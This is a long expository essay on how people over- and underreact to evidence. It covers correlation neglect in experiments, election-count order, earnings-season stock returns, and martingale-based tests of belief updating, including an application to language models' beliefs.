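*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants saw some of the evidence more than once, though nothing was hidden from them. They had to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was too high or too low by a random amount. Participants saw A's estimate directly. The other three estimates reached them through intermediaries, who each averaged one of them with A's before passing it on. The setup resembles several newspapers that all rely on the same press agency and add a little reporting of their own.

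In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw 12 from computer A and 10.5, 11 and 6 from the intermediaries. Since they knew A's number and the averaging rule, they could work out the other three estimates. For example, doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. The best estimate is the average of the four original numbers, 7.75. Averaging the four reports instead gives 9.88, because A's number then has 62.5 percent of the weight instead of 25 percent.

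On the same scale from 0 to 1, median neglect was 0.68 among the 47 participants who saw the averaged reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original numbers. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes for another group, the median was 0.65. Answers did not improve over the ten rounds. A statistical model that sorts participants into two types places 17 percent of them near the correct answer and the other 83 percent at an average neglect of 0.79. But in a simpler version of the task the median fell to zero, so most people can handle overlapping evidence when they have little else to think about.

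The container in the example held 10 items, so people who double-counted A's estimate happened to come closer to the truth than people who reasoned correctly. But double counting loses money over many rounds. Participants who saw the averaged reports earned an average of 10.25 euros, compared with 12.92 for the others. The reader's estimate errs in the same direction as the shared source, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors cancel when averaged over many rounds, so a test that looked only for a lasting bias would miss that beliefs swing too far in both directions.

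Trading did not eliminate such errors in an experiment by Enke and Zimmermann, even though traders who noticed the overlap could profit from those who didn't. Participants traded assets whose value equaled the number they were trying to estimate. Prices were too high in rounds where double counting made people optimistic and too low where it made them pessimistic. The traders most prone to the error bought heavily when prices were inflated and earned less. The error also appeared with more familiar material, when participants estimated German economic growth from two newspaper articles that reported overlapping forecasts.

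### Late leads and suspicion of fraud

A running vote count is an extreme case of overlapping evidence. Each total contains all the earlier ones, so a viewer who wants to know who won needs only the latest. But psychologists have found that people think better of a competitor who led for most of a contest, even when the final score is the same. They call this the cumulative redundancy bias.

*Stop the Count!* (Vaz, Ingendahl and colleagues, 2025) examined how this bias affects trust in elections. In seven studies with American and British adults, participants rated early leaders more favorably and were more likely to suspect fraud when the winner took the lead late. The first three studies used simulated elections. The fourth used Georgia's real vote count from the 2020 US presidential election, presented as an Eastern European election between Lukas P. and Miroslav K.

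Participants in that fourth study saw ten updates. One group saw them in roughly the order Georgia reported its votes, so the eventual winner trailed until the last update. The other group saw approximately the count as it would have looked if the precincts had reported in reverse order, and the winner led throughout. Both groups saw the same final result, then read that rumors of a rigged count had emerged and that officials denied them.

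On a scale from 1 to 10, the group that saw the late lead rated manipulation 1.04 points more likely and a wrong winner 1.31 points more likely. *Replication of a study from "Stop the Count!"* (Clearer Thinking, 2025) repeated the study with 364 participants instead of 195 and found differences of 1.14 and 1.41 points. *A comment on "Stop the Count!"* (Garro and Ortega, 2026) reanalyzed the raw data from all seven studies and reproduced the results, apart from a minor discrepancy in the fifth study that did not affect its conclusion.

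Even after the replication, it is unclear how many people the order affects. In the original data, answers from participants who saw the late lead formed two clusters, as if some had become suspicious and others had not reacted. In the replication, most answers were near the middle of the scale, which looks more like widespread uncertainty. Each person saw only one version of the count, so neither study can show how much the order changed any individual's opinion.

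It is also hard to say how much of the suspicion is a mistake. The experiment has no Bayesian benchmark for fraud, and a late reversal could be weak evidence of fraud if riggers tend to add votes at the end. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest counts reverse, and the participants had no information about which places had reported first. The more favorable ratings of early leaders are easier to criticize, because the running totals provide no information about a candidate's merits beyond what the final result provides.

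Few people seem to consider the reporting order without help. Clearer Thinking asked participants to explain their answers and had ChatGPT sort the explanations, so the percentages below are rough. Among participants who saw the winner lead throughout, about 28 percent mentioned the steady lead as a sign that the vote count was normal. Only about 7 percent mentioned that regions might report at different times, though this group had less reason to think of it than people who saw a reversal.

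The suspicion persisted even when the researchers supplied an explanation or gave the results as percentages, and partisanship did not account for it. In the fifth study, suspicion arose before the count was complete, so waiting until the final result to explain a reversal may be too late. Vaz and colleagues suggest changing how results are communicated. One obvious option is to report a decision desk's projection, which does not shift sharply every time a large county reports, but the studies don't establish that this would work.

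### Earnings season

Investors face a similar problem four times a year. Most American companies end their quarters in March, June, September and December and publish their earnings a few weeks to three months later. Guo and Wachter (2025), in *Correlation neglect in asset prices*, counted about 800,000 earnings announcements from 1971 to 2023. About 45 percent came in the first month of the new quarter, 48 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third.

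Companies that report in January give investors their first look at how business went from October to December. Other companies report on the same three months in February. If a strong economy lifted profits in the January reports, it probably lifted profits in the February reports too, and investors should already expect that. In April, companies begin to report on January to March, and investors get news about a new period.

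Guo and Wachter argue that investors don't fully allow for this overlap. When January's earnings are good, stock prices rise. When February's are also good, investors treat them partly as fresh evidence that the economy is strong, and prices rise further than they should. April's reports then fall short of the inflated expectations, and prices drop back. When January's and February's earnings are bad, prices fall too far and then recover in April.

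A small model in the paper shows the mechanism. The stock market will be worth 1 if the economy is strong and 0 if it is weak, so its price equals the probability that investors assign to a strong economy. Suppose they start at 0.50 and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already seen three observations. A good signal in January raises the price to 0.625. In February, they see the same signal again. Investors who recognize it leave the price at 0.625, while those who mistake it for a new observation raise it to 0.70. No new information supports the extra 0.075, and on average the price loses it when real news arrives in April.

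If investors recognized the repetition, January's return would not help to predict February's. Guo and Wachter tested this on the return of the whole US stock market, minus the return on a safe investment, from 1926 to 2023. They measured how much higher or lower the later month's return was, on average, for each extra percentage point in the earlier month. January, February and April stand here for the corresponding months of every quarter:

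| Years | January to February | February to April |
|---|---|---|
| 1926–2023 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 1926–1973 | +0.36 | −0.33 |
| 1974–2023 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
| 1947–2023 | +0.14 | −0.16 |

When the market did 5 points better in January, it tended to do 1.4 points better in February, and when it did 5 points better in February, it tended to do 1.4 points worse in April. Pooling all the months hides almost all of this because the continuation and the reversal cancel out, which helps explain how the pattern could go unnoticed in such heavily studied data. The pattern is only about half as strong after the Second World War, so the Depression years contribute a good deal to the full-period figures.

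Forecasts based on the pattern, using only data available at the time, would have explained 4.2 percent of the variation in monthly returns. That is a lot compared with other predictors. In a survey of 34 of them, forecasts were on average slightly worse than forecasting the historical mean. A trading strategy built on the pattern would have earned about 8 percent a year.

### What analysts expected

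Returns show what investors did, so we have to infer what they believed. Analysts' forecasts record beliefs more directly. Guo and Wachter examined how analysts' predictions of long-term earnings growth for S&P 500 companies changed from month to month between 1982 and 2024.

Analysts who raised their forecasts in January tended to raise them again in February. This alone proves little, because analysts are slow to publish and their revisions tend to continue in any month. But the link was much stronger in the second month of a quarter (0.54) than in other months (0.22), which is consistent with analysts counting February's reports as new evidence.

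The forecasts support the reversal less well than the stock returns do. The theory predicts that analysts who raised their forecasts in February will lower them in April, but they did not. The link between the two months' revisions was 0.04, which is practically zero. Guo and Wachter point out that revisions two months apart normally have a positive link of 0.21, and they read the drop as a correction hidden by the analysts' slowness. This is plausible, but it requires an adjustment that the stock returns do not need.

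Other tests tie the pattern more closely to the earnings reports. Hardly any companies report in the first five trading days of a quarter, and nearly all of the reversal came later in the month. The pattern was also strongest when February's profits most resembled January's. Guo and Wachter measured its strength by the gap between the continuation and reversal figures, which is 0.56 for the full period. The gap was 0.77 in the tenth of cases where the two months' profits were most alike and 0.08 in the tenth where they differed most, though each group contains only 42 monthly returns.

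Individual industries showed a similar pattern relative to the whole market, with a smaller gap of 0.16. The gap was wider in industries whose companies' profits move closely together, where early reports are more informative about later ones. When Guo and Wachter randomly assigned stocks to made-up industries, 99 percent of the simulations produced a gap below 0.07.

### Other explanations for the returns

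Risk may explain part of the pattern in returns, but it can't explain all of it. Investors demand higher average returns when stocks are risky, so returns could be predictable without anyone making a mistake. For risk to account for the whole pattern, the market would have to be unusually risky in February after a good January, and unusually safe in April after a good February. In 24 percent of months, the pattern also predicts that stocks will do worse than Treasury bills. Investors would have to consider stocks safer than Treasury bills in those months, which is hard to believe.

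Companies also choose when to report. Accounting research cited by Guo and Wachter has found that early reporters tend to have better news, partly because companies with bad results delay reporting. January's reports are therefore an unrepresentative fragment, and forgetting this is called selection neglect. Investors who made this mistake would be too optimistic in January and disappointed in February, so a good January would be followed by a worse February, but in the data it is followed by a better one. Selection neglect may still affect prices, but it cannot have produced this pattern.

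One of the same researchers offers a closer rival explanation. *Earnings Extrapolation and Predictable Stock Market Returns* (Guo, 2025) argues that investors use past earnings to predict future ones without recognizing that the first reports of a new quarter are much harder to predict. The similarity between reports drops abruptly when companies start reporting on a new quarter, but Guo and Wachter describe investors as assuming that reports equally close in time are equally similar. Investors who expect similarity to fade gradually will underestimate how much February's earnings resemble January's and overestimate how much April's do. After a good January, they are pleasantly surprised in February and disappointed in April.

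Both theories predict that a good January leads to a good February. Guo argues that investors underreact to what January's news implies for February and prices then catch up, whereas Guo and Wachter argue that investors react correctly in January and overreact in February. Distinguishing the two requires looking at later returns. If February's rise was an overreaction, its size should predict the fall in April, even after controlling for returns in earlier first months. Guo and Wachter found that it does, but that the signal from Guo's theory also keeps its predictive power, so both errors may well exist.

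Chance is harder to rule out than the usual calculation implies. By that calculation, noise would almost never produce a gap as large as 0.56. But researchers have searched the same century of stock returns for patterns many times, and by 2019 Guo had already posted a paper on how returns vary with the month of the quarter. The tests on industries and analysts' forecasts make a fluke less likely, but returns from years that nobody has yet examined would be better evidence.

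Even if investors neglect correlations, the laboratory result does not directly imply the pattern in the market. Guo and Wachter show this by applying Enke and Zimmermann's design to reports that arrive one after another. Suppose computer A reports 12, and an intermediary then reports 6, the average of 12 and a new estimate of 0. Someone with no other information should move from 12 to 6, the average of the two original estimates. Someone who treats the intermediary's 6 as independent averages it with 12 and arrives at 9, which is an underreaction because the evidence justified a move of 6 points, not 3.

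In a market, that error would make prices keep moving in the same direction after the second report, the opposite of what happens between February and April. Guo and Wachter reproduce the right pattern by assuming that February reports only repeat January's information. Real February reports contain both old and new information. Investors who neglect the overlap overreact to the part that repeats old news, but they can also underreact to the part that contradicts it.

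## When people overreact and when they underreact

Edwards's students reacted too little to each red chip, while Guo and Wachter's investors reacted too strongly to February's earnings. In the wider research, people usually underreact in laboratory experiments and often overreact in financial markets and in surveys of forecasters. Several theories attribute both errors to the same habits of mind, but they make different predictions about evidence that arrives in small pieces.

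### Strength and weight

In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people attend too much to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as the share of red chips in a sample or the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Weight is how much evidence there is or how credible it is, such as the size of the sample or how well the writer knows the candidate.

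Suppose one bag holds 60 red chips and 40 blue, and the other holds 40 red and 60 blue. A sample of three chips is all red. Another sample has twenty chips, 12 red and 8 blue. Starting from even odds, the log-odds on the mostly red bag after $n$ chips, of which a share $f$ are red, are

$$n \times (2f - 1) \times \ln(1.5)$$

The first factor is the weight, the second is the strength, and the third depends on how different the bags are. Three reds out of three justify a probability of 0.77. Twelve out of twenty is less striking but better evidence, and justifies 0.84.

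A reader who treats every sample as though it had ten chips would say 0.98 after the three reds and 0.69 after the twenty chips, overreacting to the first sample and underreacting to the second. Few people ignore sample size completely, but anyone who allows for it too little will make milder versions of both errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) notes that Griffin and Tversky's participants also allowed too little for the third factor, the difference between the hypotheses.

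### A middling response to every signal

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler extend this idea to the whole product, which they call signal strength. A strong signal in their sense has a large likelihood ratio, whatever the reason.

People often know which way a piece of news points without knowing how far it should move them. A good poll raises a candidate's chances, but by how much? Someone with no idea would respond to every poll as if it had typical strength, which is too much for weak polls and too little for strong ones. Someone with a rough idea, who knows it is rough, will still shade it toward the typical value. On average, the perceived strength of a signal with true strength $S$ (the size of its log-likelihood ratio) is then

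$$\text{perceived strength} = c \times S^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and gets closer to 1 as people's estimates become more precise. Edwards's model shrank every signal by the same proportion. In this one, the proportion depends on the signal, and below some crossover point the shrinking turns into exaggeration.

In their first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card from either a green or a purple deck and gave the probability of each deck. The decks had different proportions of diamonds and spades, and the researchers varied these to produce 16 signal strengths. The best fit was $c = 0.88$ and $\beta = 0.76$. Applied to bags of chips, those values give the following beliefs after one red chip, starting from 0.50:

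| Red chips in the mostly red bag | Correct belief | Belief from the fitted formula | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 55 of 100 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

The crossover from overreaction to underreaction came at 0.64. Earlier experiments were unlikely to find the overreaction because they rarely used signals that weak. None of the papers covered by a large survey of such experiments used a single symmetric signal with a correct answer below 0.60. Phillips and Edwards had seen hints of a reversal with chips that carried almost no information, though they did not pay participants for accuracy in that task.

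When the two decks were identical, 96 percent of participants answered "50 percent", which suggests that a dislike of that answer did not produce the result. A second experiment with 500 people varied the prior probability of the green deck and found the crossover at 0.68. In both experiments, the pattern was stronger in early rounds and among people whose answers were erratic, as expected if imprecise estimates cause it.

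### Basketball, betting and stock options

Card problems resemble a math exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also tested 500 basketball fans on imaginary professional games. They gave each fan a score, the time remaining and the correct probability of a win, taken from a calculator built on past games. They then announced four made or missed shots, one at a time, and asked for a new probability after each. A shot in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one in the fourth is much stronger. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it. They switched from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

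The crossover was lower here, at a signal that by the same formula should move a belief from 0.50 to about 0.55, compared with 0.64 or 0.68 for cards. Even the number of cards in the deck shifted the crossover. The theory holds that people move toward a typical strength but gives only a general idea of what they will consider typical, so it cannot predict where the crossover will fall in a new setting.

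To study settings with more money at stake, the researchers used prices from more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events and from two decades of options on the S&P 500 stock index. The option prices imply probabilities for the index's future level. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, so the researchers compared how much the prices moved with how much uncertainty disappeared. A price that rises three points and then falls back has moved without any reduction in uncertainty. For a rational forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average.

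In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little later. In basketball, the switch came near the end of the third quarter, about where the fans switched. Option prices moved too much until roughly ten trading days before expiration, when news about the index becomes much more informative. A simulation using the values from the card experiment produced the same switch from too much movement to too little, while a constant tendency to overreact or underreact did not.

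The prices are weaker evidence than the experiments because time remaining is only a proxy for signal strength, and neglect of prior probabilities can also make prices move too much. The market data are still useful because they show the switch between underreaction and overreaction where the theory predicts it, among people betting their own money.

The theory also requires people to know which way the evidence points. If they are unsure, they should adjust their estimates less, which usually means underreacting. The direction can be hard to judge in early election results. In the earlier example of a count that starts with in-person votes, candidate A's 12-point lead looked like good news for A but lowered A's chance of winning. Better estimates of the evidence's strength will not help viewers who get its direction wrong.

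### More possibilities, more overreaction

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) argues that whether people overreact or underreact depends partly on the number of possibilities. Chips drawn from one of two bags leave only two possibilities, but a young company might fail, become the next Google, or end up almost anywhere in between. In the paper's model, people form a belief in two stages.

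In the first stage, people can't keep many possibilities in mind at once, so they focus on those most representative of the signal they have just seen, meaning those that make the signal most likely relative to the others. After a company's stock price rises, for example, they focus on the possibility that it is the next Google. This is mathematically equivalent to counting the signal $\theta + 1$ times, where $\theta$ measures how much this selective attention distorts their judgment.

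The second stage is noisy evaluation. People cannot calculate precisely, even from their simplified picture, so they drift toward treating all $N$ possibilities as equally likely:

$$\text{final belief} = \lambda \times \text{belief from stage one} + (1 - \lambda) \times \frac{1}{N}$$

The first stage pushes toward overreaction and the second toward underreaction. For example, an asset might be either good, with a 70 percent chance of rising each day, or bad, with a 30 percent chance. After it rises once, the correct probability that it is good goes from 0.50 to 0.70. With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, the model's reader estimates 0.69, a slight underreaction.

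The same reader overreacts instead of underreacting if we add three intermediate kinds of asset, with chances of 40, 50 and 60 percent, and make all five kinds equally likely at the start. After one rise, the correct probability of the best kind is 0.28, but the reader says 0.33. The reader's average estimate of the asset's daily chance of rising goes from 50 to 54.9 percent, when it should go to 54.0.

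Ba and colleagues tested this with bags of colored balls. Most people underreacted, as usual, when there were two equally likely bags, but most overreacted when there were three, and overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to eleven. Even with two bags, people overreacted to surprising draws and underreacted to draws that confirmed what was already likely.

In other experiments, participants who had just seen a ball looked mostly at the bag most representative of it, and limiting their attention made the overreaction worse. When the researchers changed the display so that attention went to bags more or less at random, people underreacted on average despite the larger number of bags. Complexity therefore causes overreaction only when something draws people toward an extreme possibility.

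Noisy evaluation alone captured essentially all of the predictable variation in answers to problems with two bags. In the more complex problems, it captured only 36 percent, while both stages together captured 92 percent. This is good evidence against explaining the answers by imprecision alone, though the bags are still far simpler than an election or a company.

Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on the question they are answering. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), by Fan, Liang and Peng, found that people underreacted to a signal when they inferred a hidden state from it but overreacted to the same signal when they revised a forecast of future outcomes. The researchers attribute most of the gap to people using different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. After good news about a company, a person could therefore update too little on whether it is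 well run and still raise their forecast of its next earnings too much.

### Which corporate news draws which error

*Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News* (Kwon and Tang, 2025) proposes that whether stock investors overreact or underreact depends on the kind of news. Investors judge a product launch by remembering other launches, and the one they remember best is the iPhone's. Categories of news that include a few spectacular cases should therefore cause overreaction, even when the news itself is ordinary.

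Kwon and Tang sorted nearly 200,000 announcements by large American companies between 2011 and 2018 into 24 categories. They measured how extreme each category was by how far its largest price moves exceeded its more typical ones. They then checked whether prices kept going in the same direction over the next 90 trading days, a sign of underreaction, or reversed, a sign of overreaction. The third column below gives the later return for each percentage point of return on the day of the announcement:

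| Kind of news | Extremeness | Later return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0.33 | +0.07 | 0.04 |
| Earlier company forecast confirmed | 0.34 | +0.12 | 0.04 |
| Client announcement | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| Merger or acquisition | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.11 |
| Lawsuit | 0.47 | +0.12 | 0.15 |
| New chief executive | 0.50 | −0.42 | 0.19 |
| Merger rumor | 0.56 | −0.26 | 0.15 |

Days without news had an extremeness of 0.35. The theory predicts overreaction above that level and underreaction below it, because investors exaggerate whatever the news has made more likely than on an ordinary day. Across all 24 categories, the correlation between extremeness and later returns was −0.65. The estimates range from a continuation of 6 percent of the first day's move in the least extreme categories to a reversal of 24 percent in the most extreme. Several of the estimates are imprecise, and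 lawsuits do not fit the predicted pattern.

The theory predicts the same error for large and small announcements within a category, because a large earnings surprise is still earnings news. The overall pattern held when Kwon and Tang dropped either the smaller half of the announcements or the largest 1 percent. The pattern was clear for good news, but the estimate for bad news was too imprecise to show much.

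Kwon and Tang found underreaction to earnings in the stock price of the company that reports, while Guo and Wachter found overreaction in the whole market during earnings season. Augenblick and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that an earnings surprise is strong evidence about a company's near future and weak evidence about the economy or the distant future. Investors could then underreact to the surprise when judging the company's near future and overreact to it when judging the economy or the distant future.

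### Many small pieces or one large release

Suppose a body of evidence should move a belief from 0.50 to 0.90. If it arrives all at once, the formula from the card experiment gives 0.83. If it arrives in ten equal pieces that all support the same conclusion, and the reader revises after each, the same formula gives 0.94, because the reader overreacts slightly to each piece and the errors add up. If the pieces support different conclusions, the errors partly cancel in the final belief, but the belief still moves too much after each piece.

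That calculation applies the formula beyond what the card experiment tested. Participants who saw several cards reacted less than those who saw one card of equal total strength, and the reduction was about the same for weak and strong evidence. Adding up pieces of evidence seems to be difficult in itself, as Edwards thought. The basketball experiment is closer to a stream of news because fans revised after every shot, and they did overreact to the weak early signals.

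Griffin and Tversky's distinction also predicts that people will overreact to early evidence, for a different reason. Small samples are often extreme. Three chips from the bag with 60 reds are all the same color 28 percent of the time, while twenty chips are all the same color about once in 27,000 tries. Even if precincts report in random order, the first few on election night can look like a landslide, which is evidence with high strength and little weight. A complete count usually looks closer, and people who neglect weight will be less confident in it than they should be.

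In Ba, Bohren and Imas's model, the size of the fragments matters less than how many outcomes are still possible and which one the latest fragment brings to mind. The model suggests that people will overreact to early fragments when those are noisy and many outcomes are still possible. Once there is a clear favorite, they will underreact to further fragments that support it and overreact to a surprising one. Their tests used single draws, so extending the model to a long sequence is an inference.

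In Kwon and Tang's theory, the release schedule matters only if it changes what investors compare the news with. Investors should still overreact to a merger announcement split into ten small updates, because it is still merger news. Kwon and Tang's measure of how informative each category was explained little of the difference between categories, which is evidence against signal strength as the main cause. But we can't learn much from a category average about how investors respond to weak and strong announcements within that category.

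*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) shows why the rule that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones may fail outside the laboratory. The rule holds when people neglect one feature of the evidence, but if they neglect several, they can become too sensitive to another feature and overreact to both weak and strong signals. A precinct's election results have many such features, including its size, its past vote and the type of ballot, and a viewer may neglect most of them before considering why that precinct reported first.

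## Measuring overreaction and underreaction from a record of beliefs

Edwards knew how far his students should have moved their estimates because he had filled the bags himself. Nobody knows how far a forecaster should move after an economic report, or a model after a patient mentions chest pain. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) imagine a woman following a presidential election. Her estimate of the Republicans' chance of winning goes from 35 percent to 54, then 78, then 44. Their method can use her estimates alone, without asking experts what each piece of news was worth, because good updating leaves a statistical pattern whatever the evidence is about.

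### The martingale property

In the chip problem, the correct probability of bag A after one red chip is 0.70. Before the next draw, the reader can already work out where the belief might go. The next chip is red with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

and a red chip would raise the belief to 0.845. A blue chip, with probability 0.42, would lower it to 0.50. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

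$$0.58 \times 0.845 + 0.42 \times 0.50 = 0.70$$

which is the belief the reader already holds. The same is true of any hypothesis $H$ and any evidence $e$:

$$\sum_e P(e) \times P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(H \text{ and } e) = P(H)$$

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up all the ways in which $H$ could be true.

Under the martingale property, a rational reader's next belief equals the current one on average. A reader who expects to become more confident therefore already has a reason to be more confident now.

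"Direction" here means the average change. Suppose a candidate will win unless he makes a gaffe in the last week, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. A rational observer's belief that he will win is 0.90. It will probably rise to 1 but may fall to 0, and the average change is zero because the unlikely large fall cancels the likely small rise. The size of the next change can also be predictable, since beliefs move little when hardly any evidence is left.

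The rule still holds when evidence arrives in a systematic order, as long as the reader knows the order. In the earlier example of a count that starts with in-person votes, forecasters could see that candidate A's early share would probably fall, but their estimate of the final share did not drift predictably.

The property assumes that the reader's probabilities match how often things happen. Someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a bad prior will drift toward the truth as evidence accumulates, and an observer with enough cases could predict that drift. The test can therefore fail because of a bad prior as well as bad updating.

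### The Martingale Score

The simplest test looks for a link between beliefs and the changes that follow them. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, recorded language models' beliefs on many questions before and after further reasoning, and fitted a straight line to the changes:

$$\text{change in belief} = \beta_0 + M \times \text{prior belief} + \text{error}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational reader. If the score is 0.10, a belief of 0.80 moves up by 5 percentage points more, on average, than a belief of 0.30.

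A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to come back toward the middle, a sign of overreaction. The chips show why. The table follows three readers who have seen one red chip and are about to see another draw:

| Response ratio | Belief after one red chip | Average belief after the next chip | Predictable change |
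|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.771 | −0.074 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.616 | +0.012 |

The first reader has overreacted, so the next chip will bring the belief back on average. The third has underreacted, and its belief will gradually rise. Ordinary underreaction therefore produces a positive slope as well, and the score alone can't show whether a model is staying close to its initial belief or just responding weakly to evidence.

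The slope also misses any drift that is the same at every starting point. If a model raises all its estimates by five points, the slope is zero and the drift appears only in the intercept, $\beta_0$. The martingale property requires both the slope and the intercept to be zero.

He et al. found positive slopes in most of their settings. They mainly studied how models' opinions change as they reason, so their study provides less evidence about how models respond to news.

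### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler judged betting and option prices by comparing movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the two should be equal on average. For a belief $b$ in a yes-or-no question, they measure uncertainty as $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief.

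The proof takes one line of algebra. If the belief goes from $b$ to $b'$, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

$$(b'-b)^2 - \big[\,b(1-b) - b'(1-b')\,\big] = (2b-1)(b-b')$$

At the time of the first belief, $2b-1$ is a known number, and by the martingale property $b-b'$ is zero on average. Their product is therefore also zero on average, and so is the sum of these products over any number of steps. The proof does not depend on what the evidence is or how strong it is.

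The difference between the two quantities is excess movement. Suppose somebody's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and then to 1 when the answer comes out:

| Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Whole path | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

All of the excess comes from the return to 0.5. In general, excess movement is positive when beliefs drift toward 0.5 and negative when they drift away from it, so it measures much the same thing as the Martingale Score. If the average change is zero, the expected excess per step is $-2M$ times the variance of the prior beliefs. A step that starts at 0.5 always has zero excess, so the test can't detect an error there until a later step.

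### Why one path proves little

A rational reader could easily have produced that path. Suppose each piece of evidence points to the right answer 80 percent of the time. A reader whose belief is 0.8 then has a 32 percent chance of seeing contrary evidence next and returning to 0.5, for an excess of 0.18. The other 68 percent of the time, the belief rises to 0.94 and the excess is −0.085. The average excess is zero, so an excess of 0.18 in a single case may be due to chance.

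A single path is suspicious only if its movement is extreme. For a belief that starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty, expected movement is 0.25. Since movement is never negative, it can exceed 5 in at most 5 percent of cases without pushing the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the same 5 percent limit holds for a threshold of about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests it holds for 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take more than ten swings of 30 points before the answer came out.

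Too little movement in a single path doesn't prove underreaction. For example, a candidate might be certain to win unless he makes a gaffe, with a tiny chance of making one on each of a thousand days. If he makes none, a rational observer's belief that he will win may rise from 0.5 to 1 in tiny steps, with almost no movement by this measure.

Researchers need many sequences to detect overreaction or underreaction reliably. Augenblick and Rabin simulated readers who received evidence that was right 75 percent of the time. With 100 sequences, their test detected a response ratio of 0.85 in 63 percent of trials and a ratio of 1.2 in 62 percent. With ten sequences, those rates fell to 13 and 10 percent. Tests based on whether one change in belief predicts the next did worse in both cases.

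Dividing average movement by the average reduction in uncertainty gives a ratio that can be compared across data sets. A rational reader's ratio is 1. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.20, or 20 percent too much movement, for 3,408 volunteers who made about 593,000 forecasts of world events. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to overreact in the second half, which suggests a stable habit.

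In the simulations, the movement ratio nearly equaled the response ratio when readers misjudged only the new evidence. For example, a response ratio of 1.25 produced a movement ratio of 1.27. But readers who gave too little weight to their prior beliefs also moved too much, and a mild version of that error produced a movement ratio of 1.14. A high movement ratio therefore doesn't show which error a reader is making.

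To find out, a researcher has to know how a rational reader would have responded to the same evidence. Augenblick and Rabin show how four errors differ over a long run of equally strong signals:

| Error | Movement compared with a rational reader | Reduction in uncertainty compared with a rational reader |
|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on new evidence | more | more |
| Too little weight on new evidence | less | less |
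| Too little weight on the existing belief | more | less |
| Far too much weight on the existing belief | less | more |

### Comparing revisions with outcomes

Many forecasts predict a quantity rather than a probability, such as earnings of 10 dollars a share or 52 percent of the vote. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of such forecasts could be typical of a rational forecaster under some circumstances. Their equality still holds, but only if the forecaster also reports how uncertain the outcome is.

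If the outcomes are known, there is another way. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, test whether changes in a forecast predict its errors:

$$\underbrace{\text{outcome} - \text{new forecast}}_{\text{error}} = a + \gamma \times (\underbrace{\text{new forecast} - \text{old forecast}}_{\text{revision}}) + \text{noise}$$

A rational forecaster knows the size of the revision when making the forecast, so the revision should not predict the error, and the slope $\gamma$ should be zero. A positive slope means underreaction, because outcomes tend to be higher still after forecasters raise their estimates. A negative slope means overreaction.

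Suppose an analyst raises an earnings forecast from 10 to 12 dollars, and in cases like this the outcome averages 13. The error is 1 and the revision was 2, so the slope $\gamma$ is 0.5. The right revision was 3 dollars, and the analyst made two-thirds of it. If the old forecast was correct given the information available then, that fraction is always $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is the response ratio in dollars instead of log-odds. The same regression works for probabilities, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0.

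The slope can mislead when the forecasts are averages. Suppose good news justifies raising a forecast by 2 dollars, and every analyst raises theirs by that amount on hearing it, but half hear it a month late. In the first month, the average forecast rises by only 1 dollar, and the outcome exceeds it by 1 dollar on average. The regression therefore shows underreaction, even though no analyst underreacted. Consistent with this, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact while the consensus underreacts. Averaging the forecasts of several language models that have read different documents could likewise show underreaction when no model underreacted.

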